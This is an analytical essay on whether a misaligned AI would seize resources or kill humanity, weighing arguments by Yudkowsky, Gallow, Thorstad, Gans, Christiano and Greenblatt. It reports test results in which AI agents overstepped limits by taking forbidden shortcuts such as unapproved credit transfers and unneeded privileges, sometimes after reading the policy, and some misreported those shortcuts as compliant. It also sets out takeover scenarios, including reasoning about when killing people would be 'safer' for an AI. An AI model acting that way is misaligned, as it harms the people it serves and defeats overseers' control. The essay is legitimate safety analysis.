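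OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. This taught it to notice errors, go back and try another way, and the same methods got it through the broken test. Yudkowsky compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything. A version that won just as reliably but let its opponent have a pawn or two would be no simpler to build.

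He also thinks the market would eliminate AIs that are content with few resources. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. If that company stopped, a competitor would continue.

This is a good reason to expect persistence, but an AI can work persistently towards a small goal. o1 needed only the hidden text, and Stockfish tries to win pawns without trying to get a faster computer. Yudkowsky has two further arguments that might show why a persistent AI would also want resources without limit.

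One argument is that training could leave an AI with a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals, and a single unbounded one would be enough to make it want resources without limit. If a modest amount of resources satisfied the other 99, everything left over would go to the hundredth, however little weight it had. He expects at least one such goal because a bounded goal needs extra machinery to limit space, time and effort, which makes it more complicated than an unbounded one. That is a guess about what training tends to find, and he offers no experiment to support it. The argument also fails if pursuing the unbounded goal would interfere with one of the others.

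The other argument is that a lazy AI, one that accepts any plan that is good enough, may build an AI that isn't lazy and let it do the work. But doing the job modestly itself would also be good enough, and the lazy AI has no particular reason to prefer delegating. So laziness is an unreliable safeguard, but the argument doesn't show that it would usually fail.

### Useful to have, or rational to pursue?

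Instrumental convergence would make these details of training less important, because it implies that most goals lead to resource-seeking anyway. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this thesis conflates the claim that resources would be useful to an AI with the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Resources may be useful without being rational to pursue, because the pursuit has downsides and may fail. A billion dollars would help Gallow get many things he wants, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal was to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by hoarding resources first.

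According to Gallow, the reply that resources would cost a superintelligence very little already assumes something about its desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. His argument works for an AI whose desires are unknown, but not for a paperclip maximiser, for which a cost is a loss of paperclips.

To test the thesis itself, Gallow supposes that people know nothing about an AI's desires and treats those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. For any two options in a one-off decision, the AI is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second, so it is no more likely to prefer seizing a mine than leaving it alone.

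He does find three biases. The AI tends to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or lead to more choices later. As an example of the third, suppose the AI is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take only one. If we know nothing about its tastes, the first prize has only a one in five chance of being its favourite, so the AI will probably wait.

This looks a little like seeking power, but Gallow shows that it can work against survival. Suppose the AI can either choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of the plans begin with roulette, so an AI with random desires will usually play. The biases can also conflict. A plan to gain power may offer more choices but leave more to chance, and Gallow admits in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he discussed online, that he doesn't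 know which bias would be stronger. Even the bias towards preserving desires is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow's result therefore means that we can't conclude an AI will probably take everything just because we have no idea what it wants. His result doesn't rule out concluding that an AI with a known unbounded goal would want more resources. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also point out that it assumes total ignorance about the AI's goals, when in practice something is known about them. Developers train an AI for particular tasks, and Gallow accepts that it may well end up wanting to do those tasks. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many resources the tasks can use.

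Gallow's result is also compatible with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about stripping regions for resources. Their agent cares only about the final states of regions, and is indifferent to what happens in some of them. Gallow's agent may care about anything, including how it spends its time, so it might prefer to keep calculating digits of pi rather than spend time dismantling humanity.

Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that it often fails to predict what an agent will do. If an AI can have either a mine or a laboratory, nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants to achieve. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome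 would bring about the one it most wanted, whatever that was. If Tarsney is right, we can infer little from the thesis about an AI running a factory, and much more about one that could take over the world.

### Can one count the dangerous goals?

Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that the argument for catastrophe likewise depends on how much AIs would want power. It must show that they would want it enough to permanently disempower humanity, not just that power is useful or that AIs would pursue some of it.

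Thorstad mainly criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Most later mathematical work on power-seeking builds on it. The theorem compares what an AI would do under different rearrangements of its goal. In a simplified version, an AI can end up switched off or, if it stays on, in either of two states. Assigning the values 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes in every possible order gives six goals. The AI prefers to be switched off under two of them and to stay on under the other four. The more states it can reach by staying on, the larger this majority becomes.

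Thorstad makes three objections:

- **The theorem is about something else.** It concerns avoiding shutdown. An AI might resist being switched off without wanting to disempower anyone, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.
- **The danger would be easy to remove.** Developers could replace the "off" state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the AI could never leave. With ten dream states and two others, an AI's favourite would be in Dreamland under five-sixths of the rearranged goals. If that sounds too easy, because an intelligent AI would see all the dream states as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the first place.
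- **An AI acts on the goal it has.** Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit many different crimes against her, but their number doesn't make it a matter of luck that he is not a criminal.

The last objection is the most important. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so even if most possible goals favour seeking resources without limit, it doesn't follow that a trained AI will probably do so. The objection doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument about persistence, which concerns what training selects for and doesn't depend on how many goals are possible.

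Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand human values too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, for sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a conversation doesn't establish what a model will do when a rule prevents it from finishing a task. Experiments described below show that some models break rules they have just looked up.

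### Would a maximiser dare to build a stronger AI?

Even an AI with an unbounded goal needs the power to take what it wants, and acquiring that power could endanger the AI itself. The economist Joshua Gans models this danger in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*.

In his model, the strong can take everything from the weak, but becoming stronger uses up resources. Suppose a hundred people, ranked by strength, own 10 units each. If the AI uses up 4 units to overtake each person, it gains 6 every time and continues until it owns everything. But if it uses up 0.2 units to overtake the first person, 0.4 for the second and so on, then overtaking the fiftieth uses up all 10 units it would gain, and the AI stops there. So even an AI with an unbounded goal won't seize everything if the resources needed to become stronger increase fast enough. The AI must also be able to use what it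 takes. With today's methods it could make paperclips only from certain metals, so it would need research before it had a use for anything else.

Gans then assumes that the paperclip AI can gain power only by switching on a specialist AI that it couldn't control. The specialist would spend everything it could get on becoming stronger, so the paperclip AI leaves it off. The paperclip AI could safely switch on a research AI, which would find better ways to make paperclips but couldn't seize anything. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to get its resources by trade, so people would be no worse off.

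The paperclip AI might try giving the specialist a safer goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over. Gans doubts that this would work. Like the certainty-seeker, the specialist could never be sure that its job was finished, so it would keep gathering power in case somebody needed it again.

This reasoning also counts against the idea that a lazy AI would build a tireless servant, since the servant might turn against it. But Gans accepts that the reasoning fails if the AI can grow stronger without creating an agent with a different goal. The simplest way might be to copy itself. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would all want paperclips, and Gans defines a control problem as arising only between agents whose interests differ.

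A maximiser might also take the risk of using a specialist. Suppose it can make 1,000 clips on its own, and a specialist has a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying loyal and bringing in enough resources to make a billion. The gamble yields a million clips on average, so an AI that valued clips in proportion to their number would accept it, while one that wanted certainty would refuse. Gans avoids this result by assuming that the specialist always keeps everything. His argument therefore applies better to cautious AIs than to the maximiser in the original scenario.

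Developers may also keep making the AI more powerful for their own reasons, regardless of what it would choose. According to VoxEU's summary of the model, a greater danger is a human who deliberately creates an AI to acquire power.

### What have language models done in tests?

Researchers can check whether existing models respect limits, though they can't test a superintelligent maximiser. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put language models in simple simulations that lasted many steps. The models had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, keep one or more quantities near a target, or balance several goals with diminishing returns. Diminishing returns make a balanced mix worth more. For example, if the value of each good is the square root of its amount, 50 units each of two goods are worth 14.1 in total, while 100 units of one are worth only 10.

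The models clearly understood their goals and often behaved well for many steps, but then they tended to drift, ignoring the targets or maximising one quantity at the expense of the others. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures followed too consistent a pattern to be mere confusion. The result is troubling because the instructions set explicit limits. However, some models also began imitating their own earlier actions, so part of the drift could be repetition, which may leave a model with far too much of something it has no use for.

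*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a more realistic test. Ten models were given seven office-style computing tasks, such as preventing a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. Each model did eight versions of every task, three times each, for 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

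The rate depended strongly on whether the shortcut was useful:

| Version of the task | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

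Agents almost never took resources that wouldn't help, even when they were allowed to. This fits the idea that they seek resources as a means to an end, but they sought only limited amounts. In one blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Knowing the rules did not reliably stop agents from breaking them. A closer review confirmed 83 cases in which an agent took a shortcut to complete its task. In 69 of them, the agent had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limit. Some agents then described what they had done as approved or compliant. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the agents were coherently planning against users' interests, and most of the agents had tried the official route first.

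In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking where it was useful but unnecessary. Seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer, each doing ten tasks in a row with up to 25 turns per task. Another model searched the records for signs such as hoarding resources or gaining unneeded privileges, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. The reviewers confirmed power-seeking in 40 of 2,800 tasks, about 1.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 5.6 per cent, but often it had only started the next task without being told to.

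These results give Yudkowsky some support. Power-seeking was about nine times as common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as in those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, which had no confirmed cases of power-seeking, usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks in any version of the test, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed at least 75 per cent. As Yudkowsky would expect, the most easygoing model was also among the least useful. However, one model is weak evidence for a general rule, and some of the extra power-seeking on long tasks may have been Gemini's confusion.

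Low rates in tests like these are weak evidence of how a far stronger system would behave. Even for the models tested, zero in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2 per cent. Azarm and colleagues also warn that their tasks may be too short for resource-seeking to develop, since control of a computer might become more valuable over days or weeks.

The largest difference is that the models could gain only a few hundred credits from another department, not control of the world's mines and power stations. Yudkowsky says that people who seem to lack ambition have never had a real chance to take over the world, so nobody can infer that they wouldn't want to. The same is true of a language model, but we also can't infer that it would want to control a planet because it transferred 500 credits.

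Researchers could offer a model a fake chance of unlimited power, but a capable model might recognise the test. In *Instrumental Choices*, models clearly mentioned being tested in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, though a model might suspect a test without writing that down. Tests can still show which conditions make agents overstep their limits. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report the problem.

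## If nobody wants our atoms, how could people still die?

People could die because an AI's industry overheated the Earth or used up the land, water and sunlight they live on. An AI might also kill them to stop them from switching it off or building a rival, and competing AIs might be in too much of a hurry to spare anyone. None of this requires a use for human bodies, so the price of iron is irrelevant. But each case depends on a doubtful assumption: that industry would grow enormously without anyone stopping it, that killing people would be safer than disarming them, or that rival AIs would fail to make a deal.

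### Ants under a skyscraper

The best-known recent version of the argument from side effects is in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares summarized the argument by saying that an AI with strange goals could probably get more of what it wanted with more sunlight and more computers, so it would keep building. People would die as a side effect, like ants under a skyscraper. In the book's online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

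*The Problem*, a statement from MIRI, the research institute that Soares runs, lists the human body among the things an AI could use, along with the air, sunlight, water and food that people need to stay alive. MIRI also expects machinery that copies itself to produce so much heat and waste that the Earth could become uninhabitable "within a few months".

### How much industry would overheat the Earth?

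Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that waste heat from computing grows in proportion to its scale and speed. More efficient chips would do more work per joule, but an AI that used the saved energy to compute more would release as much heat as before.

The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet radiates as much energy into space as it takes in. It absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or one six-thousandth as much, so waste heat hardly affects the global climate today.

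Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate what would happen if energy use kept growing. The energy that a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). If industry adds heat equal to a fraction x of the absorbed sunlight, then

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + x)^(1/4)

If industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the Earth's absolute temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The Earth radiates to space like a body at about 255 kelvin (−18°C), so its radiating temperature would rise by nearly 50 degrees. The surface, which the greenhouse effect keeps at about 15°C, would reach about 69°C. Feedbacks could make this worse, since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

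Energy use would have to double about 12.6 times to reach that point, but people would be in serious trouble before then. The table combines the formula with danger levels that Balbi and Lingam take from earlier research.

| Warming at the surface | Possible effect | Industrial heat compared with today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Biodiversity collapses worldwide | 520 times | 9 |
| 12°C | Heat stress makes large areas uninhabitable for people | 1,060 times | 10 |
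| 42°C | The Earth begins to lose its water | 4,300 times | 12 |
| 54°C | Industrial heat equals absorbed sunlight | 6,000 times | 12.6 |

Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year during the industrial era. At that rate, 6°C of warming from waste heat would be about 315 years away. If energy use doubled every year, which is roughly the speed Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, that warming would be nine years away. The outcome in the bottom row of the table would follow less than four years later.

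MIRI's "few months" requires much faster growth. To double nine times in four months, energy use would have to double about every two weeks. Ordinary factories can't grow that fast, though machines that multiplied like bacteria might. The oceans would also delay the warming. Even an extra 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by only about two degrees a month, although the land would heat up faster. A few months is therefore plausible only in the most extreme scenarios, but warming that took ten or twenty years would also kill people.

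A bigger difficulty is where the energy would come from. Burning all the coal in Freitas's estimate would supply 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts for only a month or two. After that, the AI would need something like nuclear fusion on a huge scale, or sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat because, as Balbi and Lingam explain, they add only the heat from sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Perfectly black panels covering the entire planet would warm the surface by about 27°C. That is more than twice the warming at which heat stress would make large areas uninhabitable, but people would already have nowhere to grow food because the panels would cover all the land.

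The AI could also move its industry off the Earth. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a growing civilisation might generate its power and release its heat in space, or build sunshades to cool its planet. An AI might do this for its own reasons, since heat makes computers harder to cool and there is more sunlight to collect away from the Earth. But it would start on the Earth, and it could build machines that work at temperatures that would kill people. If it didn't care about people, it would move when staying hampered its machines, which could be too late to save them.

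### Farmland, water and sunlight

An industry that ran on solar power would run out of land before it overheated the planet. Panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight supply about 35 watts per square metre on average. If they provided all of the world's energy, they would need an area equal to all its cropland once energy use had doubled about five times from today's level, and an area equal to all its land after eight doublings. The AI could start with deserts, so farmers might keep their fields for a while. But an indifferent AI would choose the sites most useful to it, and farmland is often flat, accessible and close to power lines.

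Fresh water could run short even earlier. Many power stations and data centres cool themselves by evaporating water. If industry got rid of all its heat this way, after four doublings it would evaporate about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, roughly as much fresh water as people now take from rivers, lakes and the ground for all uses. Seawater and air can also cool machines, so a shortage isn't inevitable, but where fresh water was easier to use, the AI would have no reason to choose them just to leave people enough to drink.

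People also need industry to produce food, because farmers depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. An AI could cause a famine without touching any farmland if it diverted the gas and factories needed to make these supplies to other uses.

The most extreme form of habitat loss would be enclosing the Sun. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. In his 2023 post, Soares pointed out that if an AI built one, the Earth would freeze, so the AI could kill everyone without wanting anything on the planet.

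Whether the Earth would freeze depends on the design of the collectors, which would have to get rid of their waste heat. If they were closer to the Sun than the Earth is and radiated the heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would still receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation. The Earth would be dark, and crops can't grow on infrared. So people would probably starve whether or not the Earth froze, unless the AI left a gap for the Earth's share of sunlight or someone grew food under lamps.

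The Earth could also become building material. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, notes that it weighs nearly as much as all the other rocky planets together, and thinks an AI in a hurry to build a large Dyson sphere would probably take it apart. But he adds that the Earth's strong gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroids. Pulling the planet apart would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. An AI could hardly do that quickly until it had captured much of the Sun's output, and by then people would long since have lost their daylight.

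### Would anyone let this happen?

People would presumably notice an AI covering their farmland with solar panels, and *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, argues that they would fight back. They are therefore unlikely, it argues, to die passively as a side effect of explosive industrial growth. This objection identifies the main weakness of the argument from side effects, which describes what an AI might do once it had taken control or people had become unable to resist, but doesn't explain how the AI would get that far.

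The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a different criticism in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that if misaligned AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, because keeping people alive would slow the expansion so little that an extremely weak motive could be enough. He imagines that an AI with such a motive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people survive in a shelter.

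He accepts that a weak motive might not be enough in some cases. An impatient AI might care a great deal about even a short delay. An AI might also want people to survive but never get around to arranging it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, though an AI reorganising the whole planet might be better at it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of criticism in another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They argue that an AI's wish to preserve people would combine with its other preferences. Just as humans who love nature might want to rid it of parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that liked humans might want to edit them. Or it might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might also copy people's brains into a simulation and leave them there,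 ruled by whichever of them first seized control.

These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly caring AI would give people a pleasant future. They are weaker reasons to expect extinction, because people survive in some form in several of the examples. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the examples as illustrations and say they don't really expect an AI to care even this much.

A critical review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. According to the review, the risk of extinction depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Knowing how much heat industry would produce doesn't answer any of these questions.

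### Would killing people be the safest way to stop them?

If people fought back, an AI would have a reason to kill them that had nothing to do with resources, because they might switch it off. Soares worries more that people who had just built one superintelligence could build a second with different goals, which might threaten the first even if people alone did not. He thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make everything it built robust against whatever they came up with. MIRI likewise expects that an AI with an easy way to get rid of all its rivals permanently would probably use it.

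Turchin wrote his paper for future AIs to read, hoping that a dangerous one would come across it early enough to be persuaded not to kill people. He accepts that a "young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent, might want to kill people for its own safety. He estimates that being switched off would be a billion times worse for it than going without human atoms.

But he argues that mass killing would make people resist much harder, and so make them more likely to switch the AI off. The AI would do better to cooperate, sell people treatments for ageing, and build its own infrastructure until no human weapon could damage it. It would then have no reason to kill anybody.

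This argument works better against human weapons than against a rival AI, which might be able to damage things that people couldn't. But an AI that had taken over wouldn't have to kill people to stop them from building a rival. It could control the few suppliers that advanced chipmaking depends on. One reply to Soares's post was that the AI could also use a very small share of its resources to assign several AI guards to every person.

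Turchin believes an AI is most dangerous while it is young, because the threat from people shrinks as it grows. But a very weak AI can't kill everyone and would be foolish to try. Suppose that people have a chance p of destroying the AI if it leaves them alone, and that an attempt to kill them has a chance q of ending in the AI's own destruction, either because it fails or because the AI still needed human workers. If the AI cares only about survival, it will attack when q is smaller than p. Some invented numbers show how this could change over time:

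| The AI's position | p (leaving people alone) | q (trying to kill them) | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 60% | Leave them alone |
| Strong, but still vulnerable | 5% | 1% | Kill them |
| Secure | Almost zero | Almost zero | Hardly any difference |

On these numbers, the danger is greatest when the AI can probably win but could still lose later. For a secure AI, the difference is so small that almost any other reason to spare or kill people would outweigh it.

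This argument's biggest weakness is that it leaves out disarming people. Even a vulnerable AI would prefer that to killing them if it were safer, and it often would be, since people who expect to survive have less reason to fight to the death. But disarming billions of people requires machines almost everywhere, while a deadly disease spreads by itself and leaves power stations intact. An AI with good biologists and few robots might find killing easier, provided it could manage without human workers afterwards.

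An AI could also kill a great many people without trying to kill everyone. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could be very deadly. Having many rogue AIs would also make it more likely that at least one could benefit from something like a pandemic. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies might try to limit deaths.

### What is a few days' lead worth?

Competition could make AIs ruthless even if people were no threat to them. Suppose two equally strong AIs are expanding through the solar system, and protecting the Earth would delay either one by three days. If both accept the delay, each eventually gets half of everything, and people survive. A three-day delay makes almost no difference to what the AIs can do over billions of years.

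But if the two AIs' industries double in size every day and only one AI waits three days, the other's industry becomes eight times as large, and that AI might end up with eight-ninths of everything. Each AI therefore does better by not waiting, whatever the other does. If neither waits, each still gets half, and people die to save the AIs three days.

This example depends on extremely fast growth. If industry doubled only once a year, a three-day lead would make one AI's industry just 0.6 per cent larger than the other's. A lead that small would matter only if it decided a war or let one AI reach something valuable first.

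The AIs could also agree to wait, since both do equally well if neither cheats. Greenblatt therefore sees industrial races as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate effectively. Each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise. At least one would also have to want people to survive, because two completely indifferent AIs would have no reason to negotiate about the Earth.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, there would be no race, but people would face one AI with nobody to restrain it.

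Countries and companies could get into a similar race while people were still officially in charge. A country that limited its automated industry to protect rivers and farmland might fall far behind its neighbours within a few years. But unlike the AIs in the example, the people in charge would have to live on the overheated planet, which should make them more willing to agree to limits.

### Which danger is most likely?

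The alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared these dangers in a long reply to Soares's post. He gave four reasons why an AI might kill humanity:

1. Powerful AIs might fight one another and need to develop quickly or seize human resources to win. Christiano thought this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
2. A weak AI might kill many people while taking over. It might carry out threats to make others back down, or be unable to make sure that people weren't dangerous without killing them.
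3. An AI might want something that conflicts with human survival. For example, it might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or simply dislike people.
4. A completely indifferent AI might kill people incidentally while taking resources.

He thought the last of these was possible but the least likely, and did not say whether the second was more likely than the third. He thought a powerful AI would need so few resources to spare people that even a tiny preference about them, for or against, would matter more than the resources it could gain. Among the incidental causes, he thought rapid industrialisation ruining the climate was much more important than a Dyson sphere, and more plausible.

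Greenblatt's order looks different because he considers extinction more likely to result from industrial expansion than from the takeover itself. This is partly because he and Christiano classify deaths differently. If competing AIs destroyed the Earth in an industrial race, Greenblatt would attribute the deaths to industrial expansion, while Christiano would attribute them to conflict between AIs.

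Soares replied that his post was meant only to explain why a truly indifferent AI would kill people, and that whether an AI would be indifferent needs a separate argument. He didn't expect drawn-out conflicts between AIs, but he accepted that an AI might care a little about something resembling humans. He doubted this would save the people already alive, because the AI might replace them with a version it liked better.

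## How much would it cost an AI to spare humanity, and would it pay?

A powerful AI could probably spare humanity by giving up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore outweigh anything the AI gained by killing them, whether or not they were useful to it. A completely indifferent AI would still not give up even that much. So the argument depends on whether an AI that had taken over would have some reason to spare people, and guesses at the probability of that range from about 10 to 85 per cent.

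### Matter, sunlight and time

An AI that kept humans alive would give up some share of its eventual resources. Turchin estimates that share from the matter people would need. He allows ten tonnes of space habitat per person, a fifth of what the International Space Station uses by his figures (300 tonnes for six people). All of humanity would then need a little under 100 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much, and Turchin takes it to be about half of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner solar system. The habitat would use less than one part in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) of that accessible matter.

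Turchin presents this figure as the matter an AI would give up by sparing human atoms, but it is the matter needed for a human habitat. If people weigh 50 kilograms on average, their bodies contain about 1/200 as much matter as the habitat. His figure also assumes that people have left the Earth. By the same accounting, if the AI kept the whole planet intact, it would give up half of the matter within easy reach.

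Yudkowsky looks at sunlight instead. The Earth has a radius R of 6.4 million metres and is a distance d of 150 billion metres from the Sun. It catches the light that falls on a disc of area πR², while the Sun's whole output spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. People could manage with less. Eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes far more, but the sunlight on all of today's cropland is still only seven or eight parts in a trillion.

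Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for sunlight to reach the Earth would also take some engineering. According to a note in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap would not stay lined up with it by itself. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' infrared radiation away from the Earth to avoid overheating it.

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that an AI's largest loss from sparing humanity would be time. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Delay matters to an ambitious AI because the expansion of space keeps putting more distant galaxies out of reach. The volume that anything leaving the Earth could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so an AI delayed by a month would lose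 about one part in 60 billion of it. This is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humanity. He expected that sparing humanity would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. The delay would be only hours or days under the view of AI progress that he attributes to MIRI but finds implausible.

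The last column of the table applies each share to a fortune of $170 billion.

| Estimate | What the AI would give up | Share of its resources | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | Matter for a space habitat | Under 10⁻¹¹ | Under $1.70 |
| Yudkowsky | The Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Christiano | Whatever it would gain by killing people | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ | $0.17 to $170 |
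| Redwood Research, with the shrinkage above | Up to a month of expansion | Up to 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | Up to $3 |

These figures are shares of different things. Turchin counts only nearby solid matter and Yudkowsky only the light of one star, so an AI that spread across the galaxy would lose an even smaller share of its total by leaving either alone. But all four figures describe an AI that has already won. When it first takes over, the Earth is nearly everything it has, so an AI unsure of ever reaching other stars would see leaving the Earth alone as a much larger sacrifice.

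### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. He wrote that asking an AI for the Earth's sunlight is like asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he put at $170 billion, for $77, and that Arnault would say no. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something if he wanted to, but his wealth doesn't make him want to. Even if he gave the money away at random, $77 at a time, it would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

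The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about ants. Hardly anyone puts out sugar for the nearest anthill, although it would cost next to nothing. An AI would spare the 800 gigawatts only if it preferred living humans, or some result of keeping them alive, to everything else it could do with the power.

This is a sound reply to the argument from the size of the solar system, but some readers of Yudkowsky's post thought he had picked an awkward example. Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 he was imagined being asked for, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for others would have been right. Another reader pointed out that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already had, not to give them a present. A third thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from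 extinction, which is closer to the choice the AI would face.

One commenter answered with a speech by an imaginary future model, GPT-100. It said that if it gave humans an Earth, GPT-99 would want one too, as would GPT-98 and all the others, most of which had achieved more than humans ever did. It might prefer to help GPT-89, which was struggling. It added that humans had never set Africa aside for the other primates.

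The speech is a good reminder that a generous AI might favour other recipients. But people have an advantage over most of them because they already exist. An AI that takes over the Earth has to decide what happens to the people on it, while it could go forever without thinking about a particular pile of gold statues that somebody might like it to build.

### How much caring would be enough?

Suppose an AI cares about paperclips and also, to some extent, about human survival. It will spare people if

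h > ε

where ε is the cost of sparing and h is the value it places on human survival, as a share of the value of everything it could ever have. If ε is a billionth, h could be two billionths and people would live.

This makes the required motive sound smaller than it is. Suppose an AI values the survival of humanity as much as 10²⁰ paperclips. That is a high value by human standards, since today's steelworks would take about 54,000 years to make enough steel for that many. But the iron in one planet like the Earth would make some 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips, and the AI would lose roughly a quarter of a galaxy if it were delayed by a month, so it would let everyone die to avoid the delay.

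A LessWrong comment states the problem in its title: *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*. A commenter replying in the thread concedes that an AI could prefer to preserve the Earth but care more about the galaxies it would have to give up to do so. The commenter distinguishes this slight preference from slight caring, which they take to mean that the AI actually accepts small losses when it makes decisions. An AI that cared in this sense would set aside a tiny share of whatever it had, so the amount would grow as the AI did.

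Nobody knows which kind of caring an AI would be more likely to have. Humans show both kinds. The same person may give one per cent of their income to charity however much they earn, but pay no more than a few pounds to keep a café they like open.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post described how the first kind could fail in practice. Suppose an AI would pay one dollar for your survival. While it is taking the Earth apart, air, food and shelter are no longer freely available. They are complicated products that somebody has to make, and they cost more than a dollar.

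### Would a misaligned AI be slightly kind?

Christiano thinks there is a good chance that an AI would be kind enough to spare humanity, where kindness means only a willingness to spend something on helping weak creatures get what they want. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that societies spend far more than that on protecting nature, or on respecting gods they don't much believe in. He estimates that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on the wishes of weaker creatures. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind.

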